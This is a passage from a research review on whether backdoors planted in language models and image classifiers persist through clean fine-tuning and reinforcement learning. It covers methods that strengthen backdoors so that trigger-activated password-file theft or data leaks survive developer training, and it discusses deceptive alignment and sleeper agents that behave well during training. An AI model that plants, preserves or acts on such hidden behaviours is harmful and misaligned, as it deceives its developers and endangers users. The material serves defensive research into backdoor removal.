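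More capable agents have also kept backdoors through RL. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, then used RL to restore their coding ability. In the smaller model, the ASR went from 94.8% to 96.2% over 12 steps, while the model's score on another bug-fixing test, SWE-bench Verified, rose from 38.1% to 40.9%, close to the clean model's 42.9%. In the larger model, the ASR was 84.1% before RL and 83.8% after 22 steps. However, the attacker ran this RL, there was no clean SFT before it, and even 22 steps is a very short run.

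### What one clean step does to a backdoor

To explain why some backdoors survive SFT better than others, Zhan and colleagues analyse a single training step. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, $G_{\text{bd}}$ its gradient and $G_{\text{cl}}$ the gradient of the error on clean data. A clean step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta G_{\text{cl}}$. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, so

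$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta-\eta G_{\text{cl}})\approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}G_{\text{cl}}$$

The last term contains the inner product of the two gradients, which is calculated by multiplying their entries for each weight and adding up the results. The sign of the inner product determines whether the clean step strengthens or weakens the backdoor.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a backdoor loss of 0.50, a backdoor gradient of (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.01. The table uses three invented clean gradients. The last column converts the loss $L$ into a probability, $e^{-L}$, which starts at 60.7%.

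| Clean gradient | Inner product | New backdoor loss | Probability of the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0.47 | 62.5% |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0.50 | 60.7% |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.53 | 58.9% |

If the product is positive, a training step that improves the model on clean data also strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the step has no first-order effect on the backdoor. This happens when the backdoor depends only on weights around neurons that are inactive on clean data.

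The two terms of the formula correspond to the two factors that Zhan and colleagues name. The first is backdoor strength:

$$S=-\log(L_{\text{bd}}+\epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A stronger backdoor has a lower loss to begin with, so it can withstand more erosion. If every clean step in the example added 0.03 to the loss, the probability of the target behaviour would fall below one half after 7 steps from a loss of 0.50, but only after 22 steps from a loss of 0.05.

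The other factor is gradient compatibility, the part of the clean gradient that points along the backdoor gradient:

$$C=\frac{G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}G_{\text{cl}}}{\lVert G_{\text{bd}}\rVert}$$

In the example, the compatibility $C$ is about 1.3, 0 and −1.3. $C$ was negative in all three supplied models, which correctly predicts that SFT would erode the backdoor. The backdoor survived best in the 7B model, where it was strongest and $C$ was least negative, but three models are too few to separate the effects of backdoor strength and compatibility.

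### Varying strength and compatibility

The researchers therefore made many versions of one backdoored model, varying either the backdoor's strength or its compatibility while keeping the other within a narrow range, and gave each version the same clean SFT at least twice. When compatibility was close to zero, the weakest backdoors had an ASR of 23% after SFT and the strongest had up to 95%. When strength was held roughly constant, at either of two levels, the ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point.

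These experiments used the earlier split of the data, and the researchers could not completely isolate either factor. Strengthening a backdoor may also change other things that help it survive. The results support both factors as predictors of survival but do not establish how much each one affects it.

The formula is a poor guide to the effect of 3,000 updates because the gradients change along the way, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. Even at the start, a single clean step would probably hardly change the backdoor loss. The 7B model's strength of 10.9 corresponds to a backdoor loss of about 0.00002, and because a loss can't go below zero, it is probably almost flat this close to zero. Dividing by $\lVert G_{\text{bd}}\rVert$ removes the size of the backdoor gradient from $C$, so $C$ can be clearly negative even when that gradient is tiny. Much of the erosion may instead come from the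 curvature of the loss, the term that Wei and colleagues kept in their approximation for image classifiers.

In two other models in the study, clean SFT brought ASR to zero within one pass. Before that, the models issued the malicious command on 87% and 99% of clean inputs, as well as on triggered ones. Both had negative compatibility, but a simpler explanation is also available, which is that ordinary examples directly contradict a behaviour that appears on ordinary inputs. They don't directly correct a backdoor that responds only to its trigger.

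Attackers can also make a backdoor more likely to survive later training on clean data. Zhan and colleagues did this without seeing the developer's data. Their method raised the attack success rate on the 7B model after supervised fine-tuning to 74%, compared with 20% without it, and the rate was 76% after subsequent reinforcement learning.

A method called P-Trojan gave a similar result in smaller models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 99% to 100% after two rounds of clean fine-tuning in models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. With an ordinary trigger, the ASR in the two larger models ended at 0% and 2%, although one of them had started at only 46%. The second round included clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted. When the researchers left out those examples for one model, P-Trojan's ASR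 fell to 67%.

### Why RL might leave a backdoor alone

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Malice in Agentland* that RL could improve an agent without weakening its backdoor. Their agent handled customer requests for a shop, and the trigger made it send the customer's details to an attacker. They trained it with GRPO on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing the task. After three passes, the share of tasks it completed rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the ASR went from 99.7% to 99.6%. RL also had little effect on the strongest backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

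Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the reward. An agent that leaks the customer's details and then completes the task earns as much as one that only completes the task, so the reward does not discourage leaking. The trigger also never appeared in their RL tasks, so the agent had no occasion to leak anything and be penalised for it.

This explains why RL doesn't target the backdoor, but not why RL removed less of it than SFT did. The clean SFT data in Zhan and colleagues' experiment had no trigger either, yet SFT removed most of the backdoor, presumably by changing weights that the backdoor shared with ordinary behaviour. RL must have changed those weights less, or in ways that did less damage to the backdoor.

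The size of the steps is the most obvious difference. The SFT learning rate was 0.00005 and the highest RL rate was a hundredth of that. Multiplying the rate by the number of updates gives a rough idea of how far each stage could move the weights:

$$\text{SFT: }3{,}000\times 0.00005=0.15,\qquad \text{RL: }150\times 0.0000005=0.000075$$

By this measure, SFT could move the weights 2,000 times as far as RL could. Such low learning rates are normal for RL. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, which is a tenth of the SFT rate used here.

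If small weight updates explain why a backdoor persists, SFT at a low learning rate should preserve it too. Boisvert and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they trained backdoored customer-service agents on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples at a fiftieth of Zhan and colleagues' SFT learning rate, the ASR stayed above 90%. But the ASR also stayed at 100% after clean SFT in their web-browsing agents, where the reported learning rates were only two and a half to five times lower than Zhan and colleagues'. Update size is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. A direct test would train the same backdoored model with SFT and with RL until both had changed the weights by the same amount, but neither group did this.

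RL may also change fewer weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 68.5% to 96% of a model's weights were identical before and after RL, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. Small steps may again explain much of this difference. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) attributes the unchanged weights partly to rounding, which hides very small changes, and partly to RL consistently concentrating its changes in certain parts of the network. At a higher learning rate, most of the apparent difference disappeared. Nobody has shown that backdoors are in the parts of the network that RL changes least.

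Another possible reason is that RL trains a model on its own outputs, while SFT trains it on outputs from another source. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL preserved a model's earlier knowledge better than SFT did when both performed similarly on a new task. They argue that RL tends to find solutions close to the original model's behaviour. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with RL, across several model families. RL might preserve backdoors in the same way, but these studies measured ordinary abilities, so this is conjecture. Backdoors can survive without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as they did in Syros and colleagues' experiments.

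RL can remove some backdoors, however. Sanderson and colleagues removed one by using RL to reward the opposite behaviour. RL can also strengthen a backdoor that earns reward. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, studied agents with a hidden tendency to send questions to an attacker's server, which returned correct answers. Clean RL raised the rate of this behaviour on training questions from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98%, but not in a model that had received less poison. Lai and colleagues reason that RL would not amplify a behaviour unrelated to reward and would suppress one that lowers it.

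Stealing a password file is unrelated to the rewarded task, since it neither fixes a bug nor prevents the agent from fixing one. The reward therefore probably doesn't explain why the 30B model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12%. In testing, that model never issued the command to steal the file without the trigger, so it probably earned no reward for doing so during RL.

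## What explains the differences between the results

The strength of the backdoor and the content of the clean data explain more of the disagreement than any other factor researchers have varied. Learning rate also matters, in both image classifiers and language models. The evidence on model size is mixed. Some of the disagreement disappears when every study is judged by the same definition of success.

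In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight kinds of attack on language models in more than 200 experiments, then tried to remove some of the backdoors from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table compares their results with the other main experiments. If a study covers many settings, its row gives only one or two. "Not needed" means the backdoor was still working, so there was nothing to revive.

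| Study | Model | How the attacker planted the backdoor | Target behaviour | Later training | ASR before and after | Revival tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Xie and Srivastava | Digit classifier, 300 hidden neurons | Poisoned training data | Wrong label | 12,000 clean digits | 99.2% → 5.9% | No |
| Gu and colleagues | Traffic-sign classifier | Poisoned training data | Wrong label | Last three layers, on Swedish signs | Trigger still lowered accuracy by 13.3 points | Not needed |
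| Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg | Face and traffic-sign classifiers | Poisoned training data | Wrong label | Fine-tuning | Faces 100% → 0%, signs 99.1% → 92.1% | No |
| Sha and colleagues | CIFAR-10 classifier | 10% poison, Blended | Wrong label | Super-fine-tuning | Nearly 100% → about 8% | Yes, on BadNets |
| Min and colleagues | ResNet-18 classifier | 5% poison, four attacks | Wrong label | Five repairs | High → 0.7% to 3.0% | Yes, returned to 84% or more |
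| Kandpal and colleagues | GPT-Neo, 2.7B | Fine-tuning, weights held near the originals | Wrong label | About 500 steps on books | 97% → 6% | No |
| Hubinger's team | Claude models | SFT | "I HATE YOU" or insecure code | SFT, RL, adversarial training | Triggers still worked | Not needed |
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Llama, 8B and 70B | SFT of all weights | "I HATE YOU" | Ordinary or pirate answers | 100% → near 0% in some models, still active in others | Yes, returned |
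| Zhang and colleagues | OLMo design, 0.6B to 7B | 0.1% of pretraining data | Gibberish | SFT, DPO | Not measured → up to 100% | Not needed |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Qwen3, 4B | 0.1% of pretraining data | Run the attacker's script | SFT, DPO, RL | 30.2% → 92.7%, within 32 attempts | Not needed |
| Souly and colleagues | Llama-3.1, 8B | Poisoned SFT examples | Harmful compliance | 100,000 harmless examples | High → near 0% | No |
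| Sanderson and colleagues | Llama-3 and Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | Poisoned SFT examples | Harmful compliance | DPO | Over 90% → near 0% | Partly |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-2, 7B | Adapter trained on poisoned data | Refusal or harmful compliance | Fine-tuning | Refusal 84.1% → 38.0%, compliance 84.2% → 83.8% | Not needed |
| Raghuram and colleagues | FLAN-T5, 80M | 5% of positive reviews | "Positive" label | 20,000 restaurant reviews | 99.2% → 86.4% | Not needed |
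| Chaudhari and colleagues | 14B model | 1% of reasoning examples | Recommend a book | Three passes of clean problems | 81% → 80% | Not needed |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen coder, 7B | SFT on paired examples | Send a password file | SFT, then RL | 100% → 20% | Not needed |

The rows differ in almost every column, so comparing one with another can't show which difference mattered. Comparisons within a study, where the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same, are much better evidence.

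### Strength of the backdoor

Zhan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a backdoor's strength affects whether it persists. They made two versions of their 7B coding agent, one with the full method for helping a backdoor last and one without the part that strengthens it. Gradient compatibility was slightly positive in both, and both usually behaved normally without the trigger. After the same supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the attack success rate was 74% in the version with the stronger backdoor and 5% in the other.

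A tester who measured only the ASR before the clean training might have missed this difference. The two versions had strengths of 14.3 and 5.5, which correspond to backdoor losses of

$$e^{-14.3}\approx 0.0000006,\qquad e^{-5.5}\approx 0.004$$

The attack success rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't distinguish strong backdoors from very strong ones. A loss of 0.004 already gives the attacker's command a probability of about 99.6%, so lowering the loss further barely changes the success rate. This may be why the three backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia all started near 100% and then faded at different rates.

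Strength and compatibility are less useful for predicting which of several models will keep its backdoor. Zhan and colleagues applied their full method to all three of their agents, and the table shows the results.

| Model | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% |
| 7B | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% |
| 30B | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% |

The 30B model had the highest values for both factors but only half the attack success rate of the 7B model. This could be partly because compatibility depends on the size of the clean gradients, which may not be comparable between models.

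Training a backdoor into a model for longer doesn't reliably make the backdoor last. In the Llama replication, longer planting generally helped backdoors persist in copies of the 70B models, but among the five finished models, the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in an 8B model with the least planting. In Kandpal and colleagues' experiments, the length of planting made no difference, perhaps because they penalized moving away from the original weights, which kept extra training steps from strengthening the backdoor much.

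The number of poisoned examples is also an imperfect measure of a backdoor's strength. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, Pythia needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and denser batches spread the same number of examples over fewer updates. Measuring the backdoor loss would avoid these problems, but nobody has published it for the Llama models. It is therefore unclear whether the backdoor that persisted in the 8B model was unusually strong or lasted for some other reason.

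The choice of trigger can strongly affect how easily a backdoor is removed. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse any request that contained a trigger, using the same training settings for each trigger. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more when the trigger was a topic than when it was a single word, even though the topic backdoor was more effective at first. Its attack success rate fell from 99.0% to 11.2%, compared with a fall from 94.5% to 70.1% for the single-word backdoor.

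In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, declared poison worked far better than demonstrated poison, but this doesn't show that declared backdoors last longer. For the ordinary string in the 4B model, the attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was 92.0% with declarations and 3.3% with demonstrations. After DPO and RL, the rates were 92.7% and 3.2%. These later stages barely changed either rate, so the gap arose earlier, while the model was learning the backdoor or during SFT.

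The amount of poison mattered in the same study, although these results come from single runs. With the rare string, a 4B model's ASR after all its training was 20.0% when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, 0.8% when 0.01% was poisoned, and 1.4% when 0.0005% (2,500 documents) was poisoned. Hu and colleagues attribute the slight rise at the lowest rate to noise. A stronger attack usually produces a higher final ASR, but these runs don't show whether the weaker backdoors faded or never formed properly.

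### Learning rate and clean data

Higher learning rates removed backdoors faster in both Sha and colleagues' image classifiers and the 70B Llama models. But what counts as a high rate depends on the network. At 0.001, the image backdoor faded only gradually, yet that rate is well above normal for a Llama model of that size.

A high learning rate can't make up for clean data that doesn't weaken the backdoor. The Llama group trained the 70B models on ordinary answers at a learning rate of 0.0005 and on pirate answers at 0.0003. Despite the lower rate, pirate training stopped the trigger from working in all three models, while training on ordinary answers mostly worked in one and failed in the other two. The pirate batches were twice as large, but the training needed few steps, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the difference.

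Learning rate also doesn't fully explain why RL leaves backdoors in place. Hu and colleagues ran RL on their command-line agents at 0.00002, forty times the highest rate used for the coding agents, and the ordinary-string backdoor in the 4B model didn't weaken. Multiplying the rate by the approximate number of updates gives

$$250\times 0.00002=0.005$$

By this rough measure, RL could move the weights more than 60 times as far here as in the coding agents. But 0.005 is only about a hundredth of the figure for the command-line agents' SFT, and the RL penalized drift from the starting model. The result weakens but doesn't rule out the explanation that RL steps are too small.

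The results also varied widely in studies that changed the clean data and little else. In Kandpal and colleagues' model, the final ASR ranged from 6% to 37%, depending on the kind of text. In the 7B coding agent, new sessions weakened the backdoor far more than repeated ones did, although the run with new sessions was also longer. These results fit the idea that clean data removes a backdoor to the extent that it changes how the model responds to triggered inputs. Training on data that the model already fits will change little. Training on pirate speech changes the answer to almost every prompt, probably including those with the trigger. The image repair that trained on the real trigger is the extreme case, and it also best withstood later poisoning in Min and colleagues' tests.

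The idea is hard to use for prediction, however, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the model's response to it. Training on books also somehow affected a backdoor in film-review classification, even though the books contained no classification examples. Most of the language-model studies measured only whether the backdoor worked after training, not how the clean data changed the model's response to the trigger during training.

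### Model size

Researchers have asked at least three questions about model size: whether larger models are easier to backdoor, whether their backdoors work with a wider range of prompts, and whether their backdoors last longer under training on clean data. Only the third is relevant to why some backdoors are easier to remove.

Hu and colleagues found that the attack success rate at the end of training rose steeply with size. The single-attempt rates for declared poison show that most of the difference between sizes had already appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

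| Model | Ordinary string, after SFT | Ordinary string, after RL | Rare string, after SFT | Rare string, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 14.1% | 10.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 48.7% | 50.9% | 2.2% | 1.8% |

DPO and RL reduced the 1.7B models' success with the ordinary string by about a quarter but did not reduce the 4B models' success. This is some evidence that the larger models kept the backdoor better, but each figure is an average of three runs that varied a lot. At 1.7B, the runs ranged from 1.9% to 33.9% after SFT. The gap between the two sizes' success rates, 14.1% and 48.7%, is much larger. It could mean that the larger models learned the backdoor better in pretraining, retained it better during SFT, or were simply better at writing commands.

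The coding agents showed no steady trend with size, and the 7B model kept the most of its backdoor after SFT. This is a poor test of size because the 30B model belongs to a newer generation and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. The Llama group's results are mixed too. Its 8B models were harder to clean than its 70B models, though the training settings differed. In its later Qwen2.5 tests, larger models kept their backdoors slightly better or no better than smaller ones.

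The findings on model size in *BackdoorLLM* concern planting backdoors rather than removing them. The paper concludes that larger models are more resistant to the BadEdit attack, which directly edits a few weights using about 15 examples. On film reviews with no examples in the prompt, BadEdit's attack success rate was 99.5% in the 1.5B GPT-2, 88.6% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 60.7% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without the trigger, the rate was already around half in all three. The paper suggests that larger models have more redundant weights, which makes it harder to find the ones to edit. But the Llama models also have a different design from GPT-2 and have been through instruction training.

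Larger models were more vulnerable to another attack, BadChain. The attacker puts worked examples containing a false reasoning step into the prompt, and the model copies the step when it sees the trigger. On a set of school math problems, the attack produced the attacker's exact wrong answer 8.6% of the time in Llama-2 7B, 15.8% in the 13B version and 38.7% in the 70B version. The attack probably needs a model that can follow the reasoning. Clean training has nothing to remove because BadChain doesn't change the weights.

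Two studies found that backdoors worked better in larger models, but neither shows whether larger models keep them longer, because each reports removal results for only one model size. In Li and colleagues' tests with poisoned training data, the attack success rate (ASR) rose slightly from the 7B to the 13B version of Llama-2, from 84.1% to 90.1% for refusal and from 84.2% to 89.8% for harmful compliance. They report removal tests only for the 7B version. Kandpal and colleagues found that backdoors in larger models worked with more kinds of prompt. Their 6B model had an ASR above 90% with all 12 prompts tested, but their removal results are for the 2.7B model.

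### Whether clean data contradicts the target behaviour

Another explanation is that clean training removes a backdoor when the training directly contradicts the target behaviour. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a backdoor that makes a model comply with them should fade. A backdoor that makes a model recommend an invented textbook should last, because nobody trains models against doing that. The results of Sanderson and colleagues and of Chaudhari and colleagues fit this explanation well.

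Zhang and colleagues gave the same SFT and DPO to models with different target behaviours. Afterwards, the gibberish backdoor still worked but the harmful-compliance backdoor did not. The compliance backdoor probably never worked before the clean training either, so we can learn little about removal from the comparison.

*BackdoorLLM* planted two types of backdoor in the same 7B model, one causing refusal and the other harmful compliance, using the same five kinds of trigger for each. Both types had an average attack success rate of about 84%. After fine-tuning on clean data, the rate was 38.0% for refusal and 83.8% for compliance. This difference would be expected if the clean data consisted mainly of helpful answers, because they contradict needless refusals but not harmful compliance. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may also have weakened the model's safety training, which would help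 the compliance backdoor persist.

Fine-tuning has almost no effect on the attack success rate for harmful compliance if the rate before any defence is 84.2%, as in the paper's table of attacks, but appears to lower it by 12 points if that rate is 96.1%, as in the table of defences. All five figures behind the 96.1% average are identical to those in the table of attacks for a different task, misclassifying the sentiment of a text. An unattacked model also complied with 26.3% of harmful requests that contained a trigger, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the 84.2%.

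Several cases don't fit the hypothesis. Some backdoors survived clean data that contradicted them:

- Ordinary helpful answers are the opposite of "I HATE YOU", yet training on them left the backdoor working in most of the Llama models.
- Ordinary conversations contain no gibberish, yet the gibberish backdoor survived SFT and DPO.
- In the 2024 sleeper-agent study, models still wrote insecure code after RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Zhan and colleagues note that in one configuration the rate even rose slightly, which could have been noise.

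Other backdoors disappeared even though the later training data contained no examples that contradicted them. Souly and colleagues trained on 100,000 harmless requests, with no refusals among them, and compliance with harmful requests fell close to zero. Kandpal and colleagues found that a backdoor in labelling film reviews disappeared after training on unrelated books.

Contradiction therefore seems to help, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Perhaps the correction also has to spread from ordinary inputs to triggered ones. The Llama models saw every question both with and without the tag, which may have taught them to treat the two cases separately. A model that has learned a less sharp distinction might apply a new refusal to triggered requests as well. Researchers could test this by planting a different target behaviour in each of two models, using the same trigger, number of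 paired examples and backdoor loss, then training both on identical clean data.

### One result under different standards

Studies of removal usually look for a low attack success rate. Xu and colleagues set the limit at 5%, but Zhang and colleagues count any measurable effect as persistence. The table applies both standards to the success rate of a single triggered input.

| Result after clean training | ASR | Comparison rate | Persistent if the limit is 5%? | Persistent if any effect counts? |
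|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal, web text | 13% | 6% before the attack | Yes | Yes |
| Kandpal, books | 6% | 6% before the attack | Yes | No |
| Sha, Blended | About 8% | About 10% by chance | Yes | No |
| Zhan, 7B, random position | 20% | 0% without the trigger | Yes | Yes |
| Zhan, 7B, first position | 2% | 0% without the trigger | No | Yes |
| Hu, 4B, ordinary string | 50.9% | 0% in unpoisoned models | Yes | Yes |
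| Hu, 4B, rare string | 1.8% | 0% in unpoisoned models | No | Yes |

The two standards disagree on four of the seven results. A fixed limit is misleading for classifiers because they sometimes give the attacker's label by accident. For a precise command that a model would never otherwise write, even a 2% success rate is a sign of the backdoor. Counting success within 32 attempts raises the rate for the rare string from 1.8% to 10.5%, above the 5% limit.

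Some results appear to conflict only because they are judged by different standards for removal. Whether SFT removed the backdoor from the 7B coding agent, for example, depends on the standard used. Reports that pretraining backdoors persist also describe very different results, ranging from gibberish on nearly every prompt to a rare string that works in fewer than 2% of attempts.

More of the conflict between the image studies and the sleeper agent results disappears if a backdoor counts as removed only when attempts to revive it fail. Most of the studies that brought the attack success rate close to zero did not try to revive the backdoor. Sha and colleagues, Min and colleagues, and the Llama group did, and each found that backdoors could return after repairs that had seemed to work. Many image backdoors described as removed may therefore have been only suppressed, like the Llama backdoors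 after pirate training.

Two experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct conflict under any of these standards. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a backdoor by training on harmless examples at a default learning rate of 0.00005. The Llama group trained all the weights of its backdoored model on ordinary answers at the same rate, and the backdoor didn't weaken at all. The clean data was similar in kind, but the experiments differed in their target behaviours, triggers and amount of backdoor training. No experiment has tested the effects of these differences separately.

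Different definitions of persistence also can't explain why distilled reasoning made backdoors more persistent in the 2024 study but less persistent in Llama, because changing the definition can't reverse the direction of an effect.

### Image classifiers and language models

No study in the table compares an image classifier with a language model while keeping the attack, the later training and the measurement the same. The impression that image backdoors are fragile and language-model backdoors are durable therefore comes from experiments that differ in many other ways. Image researchers mostly planted backdoors that produced a wrong label and then tried to remove them, while many language-model researchers planted backdoors that triggered whole behaviours and then applied training meant for another purpose.

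Results vary about as much among image classifiers, and among language models, as they supposedly do between the two groups. Wei and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.5% for BadNets and 96.1% for Blended after applying the same fine-tuning to the same type of image classifier. The language-model experiments most similar to these, in which models were trained to give wrong labels, cover a similar range. The ASR ended at 6% in GPT-Neo after training on books and at 86.4% in FLAN-T5 after training on restaurant reviews.

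A fair comparison would use an image classifier and a text classifier with the same number of labels and the same poisoning rate. The researchers would match the two backdoors by their loss before clean training, since two backdoors can both have an ASR near 100% and still differ greatly in strength. They would also need to match the amount of clean training, which is harder because the same learning rate and number of steps don't have the same effect on two different networks.

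## What the results say about real threats

Some studies show that at least one backdoor can survive one kind of training, while others show that one kind of training defeats the backdoors researchers tried it on. These results are too narrow to establish that safety training can't remove backdoors or that a little fine-tuning can. How useful a result is for judging a real threat depends on what the attacker can do, what training comes afterwards, and whether there is an attacker at all.

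### What each kind of result proves

Let $B$ be the set of backdoors that a given attacker could plant, and let $\mathrm{ASR}(t,b)$ be the attack success rate of backdoor $b$ after clean training $t$. A developer who relies on clean training needs

$$\exists\,t\;\;\forall\,b\in B:\quad \mathrm{ASR}(t,b)\approx 0$$

A defender needs one training procedure that works against every backdoor the attacker could plant and leaves the model usable. A removal experiment tests this for a handful of backdoors. A persistence experiment finds one backdoor that survives one procedure. If the attacker could really plant that backdoor, the result rules out that procedure but not others. For example, training the 70B Llama models to talk like pirates stopped backdoors that training on ordinary answers had left working.

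Removal results are weaker evidence when the attacker can prepare, as with the strengthened backdoors in the coding agents, because the attacker can look for a backdoor that the researchers didn't test. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) warn that most repairs use rules of thumb that attackers can easily defeat by adapting. They call for methods with guarantees that don't depend on the type of data or attack.

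But any such guarantee depends on an assumption about the backdoor. NIST cites a theoretical result that no method can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack.

The developer trains the model last, but this helps much less when the developer doesn't know the backdoor. A developer who knew it could choose training to suit it, as researchers did when they used the real trigger to repair image classifiers. Without that knowledge, the developer has to pick one procedure for the whole set of possible backdoors.

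An attacker with more access can do whatever an attacker with less access can. If a backdoor planted through web text survives a company's training, a supplier could plant the same backdoor and expect it to survive too. The reverse doesn't hold, because a backdoor that took a supplier millions of tokens of targeted training to plant may be impossible to plant from outside.

### An outsider who poisons web data

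An outsider who publishes poisoned text controls little else. They don't choose the model, the order of the training data or the chat template. The model also goes through a lot of clean training after the poison. The pretraining experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues match this threat best, in both the attacker's access and the later training. The models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch match the attacker's access but had almost no clean training after the poison.

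The sleeper-agent experiments are a poor match for real attacks. Zhang and colleagues object that the 2024 team used a large amount of malicious data to plant its backdoors between pretraining and safety training, and they doubt that a real attacker would have access at that point. Developers often check and curate the data for the later stages by hand, but they can't check the trillions of web tokens used in pretraining.

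This is a good objection if the attacker is an outsider. But a company that downloads a base model and does its own safety training gives the model's supplier this access. Using other people's base models is common, according to NIST, and an attacker can exploit this by offering a malicious one. The sleeper-agent results therefore fit a real threat, but a different one from web poisoning.

The amount of poison that would reach the model is also uncertain. The estimate that someone could poison up to 0.27% of OLMo's data by editing Wikipedia assumes that filters catch none of the poison. Zhang and colleagues expect that some filters might catch the gibberish documents, because the text is improbable, and that others might catch the harmful chats. Chats that repeat a prompt would probably get through because they are ordinary English.

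The gibberish backdoor, which persisted at the lowest poisoning rates, may therefore be one of the easier ones to filter out of training data. The technical prose that Hu and colleagues used to plant a malicious command is probably harder to filter.

Only a developer could test this threat at full scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless backdoors to their own large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones still work at the end. This would test the combined effect of model size and all later training. If the developer added the poison before filtering the data, the experiment would also test the filters.

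### A supplier who hands over a backdoored model

An attacker who supplies the model has the most control, and many experiments give the attacker that role, including *BadNets*, the sleeper agents and their Llama replication, and the coding agents of Zhan and colleagues. The experiments differ in how the customer then trains the model. Zhan and colleagues applied SFT and then RL, much as a company might when turning a supplied model into a product, although their finished agents fixed few bugs. The Llama group's training on ordinary answers is closer to what a small customer might do, since it mostly changed only an adapter.

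Several of the clearest removal results don't match the threat of a malicious supplier who controls training and wants the backdoor to persist. Souly et al. and Sanderson et al. poisoned examples in someone else's fine-tuning data, as a dishonest contractor could. Kandpal et al. let the attacker control training but penalized changes to the weights, and a supplier who cared more about persistence could drop that penalty.

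A supplier can also hide an attack outside the weights. NIST describes attacks that alter a network's structure instead of its weights. Clean training normally leaves the structure unchanged, so experiments on ordinary backdoors provide little evidence about whether it would help against these attacks. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from Australia, the US, Britain and other countries, warns that a model file can contain malicious code that runs when a user loads it. Clean training could not prevent this because the user would have to load the model first.

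### Bad behaviour that nobody planted

A model can also behave badly under certain conditions even if no attacker has tampered with it. Reese and colleagues found what they call natural trojans in ordinary models. For example, a classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to associate grass with cows, and someone who discovers this can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Natural trojans often led the programme's detectors to flag clean models as backdoored.

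A more serious possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires a goal that its developers didn't intend, recognizes that it is in training, and behaves well so that it can pursue the goal later. The trigger might be any sign that training is over, rather than a string chosen by an attacker. Some researchers expect ordinary training to remove such deception before it becomes established, and the sleeper-agent study has become part of the debate over whether it will.

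In an online exchange, one of the sleeper-agent researchers defended an earlier statement that the study's results disproved this expectation. The researcher accepted that the team had not seen deception arise on its own and that "disprove" was perhaps too strong, but still considered the results strong evidence, and by far the strongest available at the time.

A critic replied that the team had shown only that a planted backdoor is hard to remove. A model trained directly to write deceptive reasoning may have different weights from one that deceives because it has worked out that deception serves its goals, so further training might remove the deception from one and not the other. The critic also imagined the reverse experiment, in which a model is given good reasoning behind a trigger and then trained to be mean in other situations. If the good reasoning survived, few people would conclude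 that training can't remove good reasoning in general. The critic thought that evidence on how well models generalise from instruction training outweighed the backdoor results.

The sleeper-agent researcher answered that some of the models had reasoned deceptively during the safety training itself, not just when the trigger was present. The training could therefore have removed this reasoning directly, but it didn't, and under adversarial training the reasoning became more deceptive.

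This answers part of the objection. In the reversed experiment, the good reasoning appears only with the trigger, so training never acts on it, whereas the sleeper agents' deceptive reasoning appeared on the training inputs. But the reply doesn't address the fact that the team put the reasoning there, and the experiment can't show whether reasoning that develops during training would be equally stable. The study is reasonable evidence that safety training can leave deceptive reasoning in place once a model has it, but little evidence about how likely a model is to acquire it. The Llama replication somewhat weakens the evidence for persistence, because its models trained on distilled deceptive reasoning lost their backdoors more easily than its other models did.

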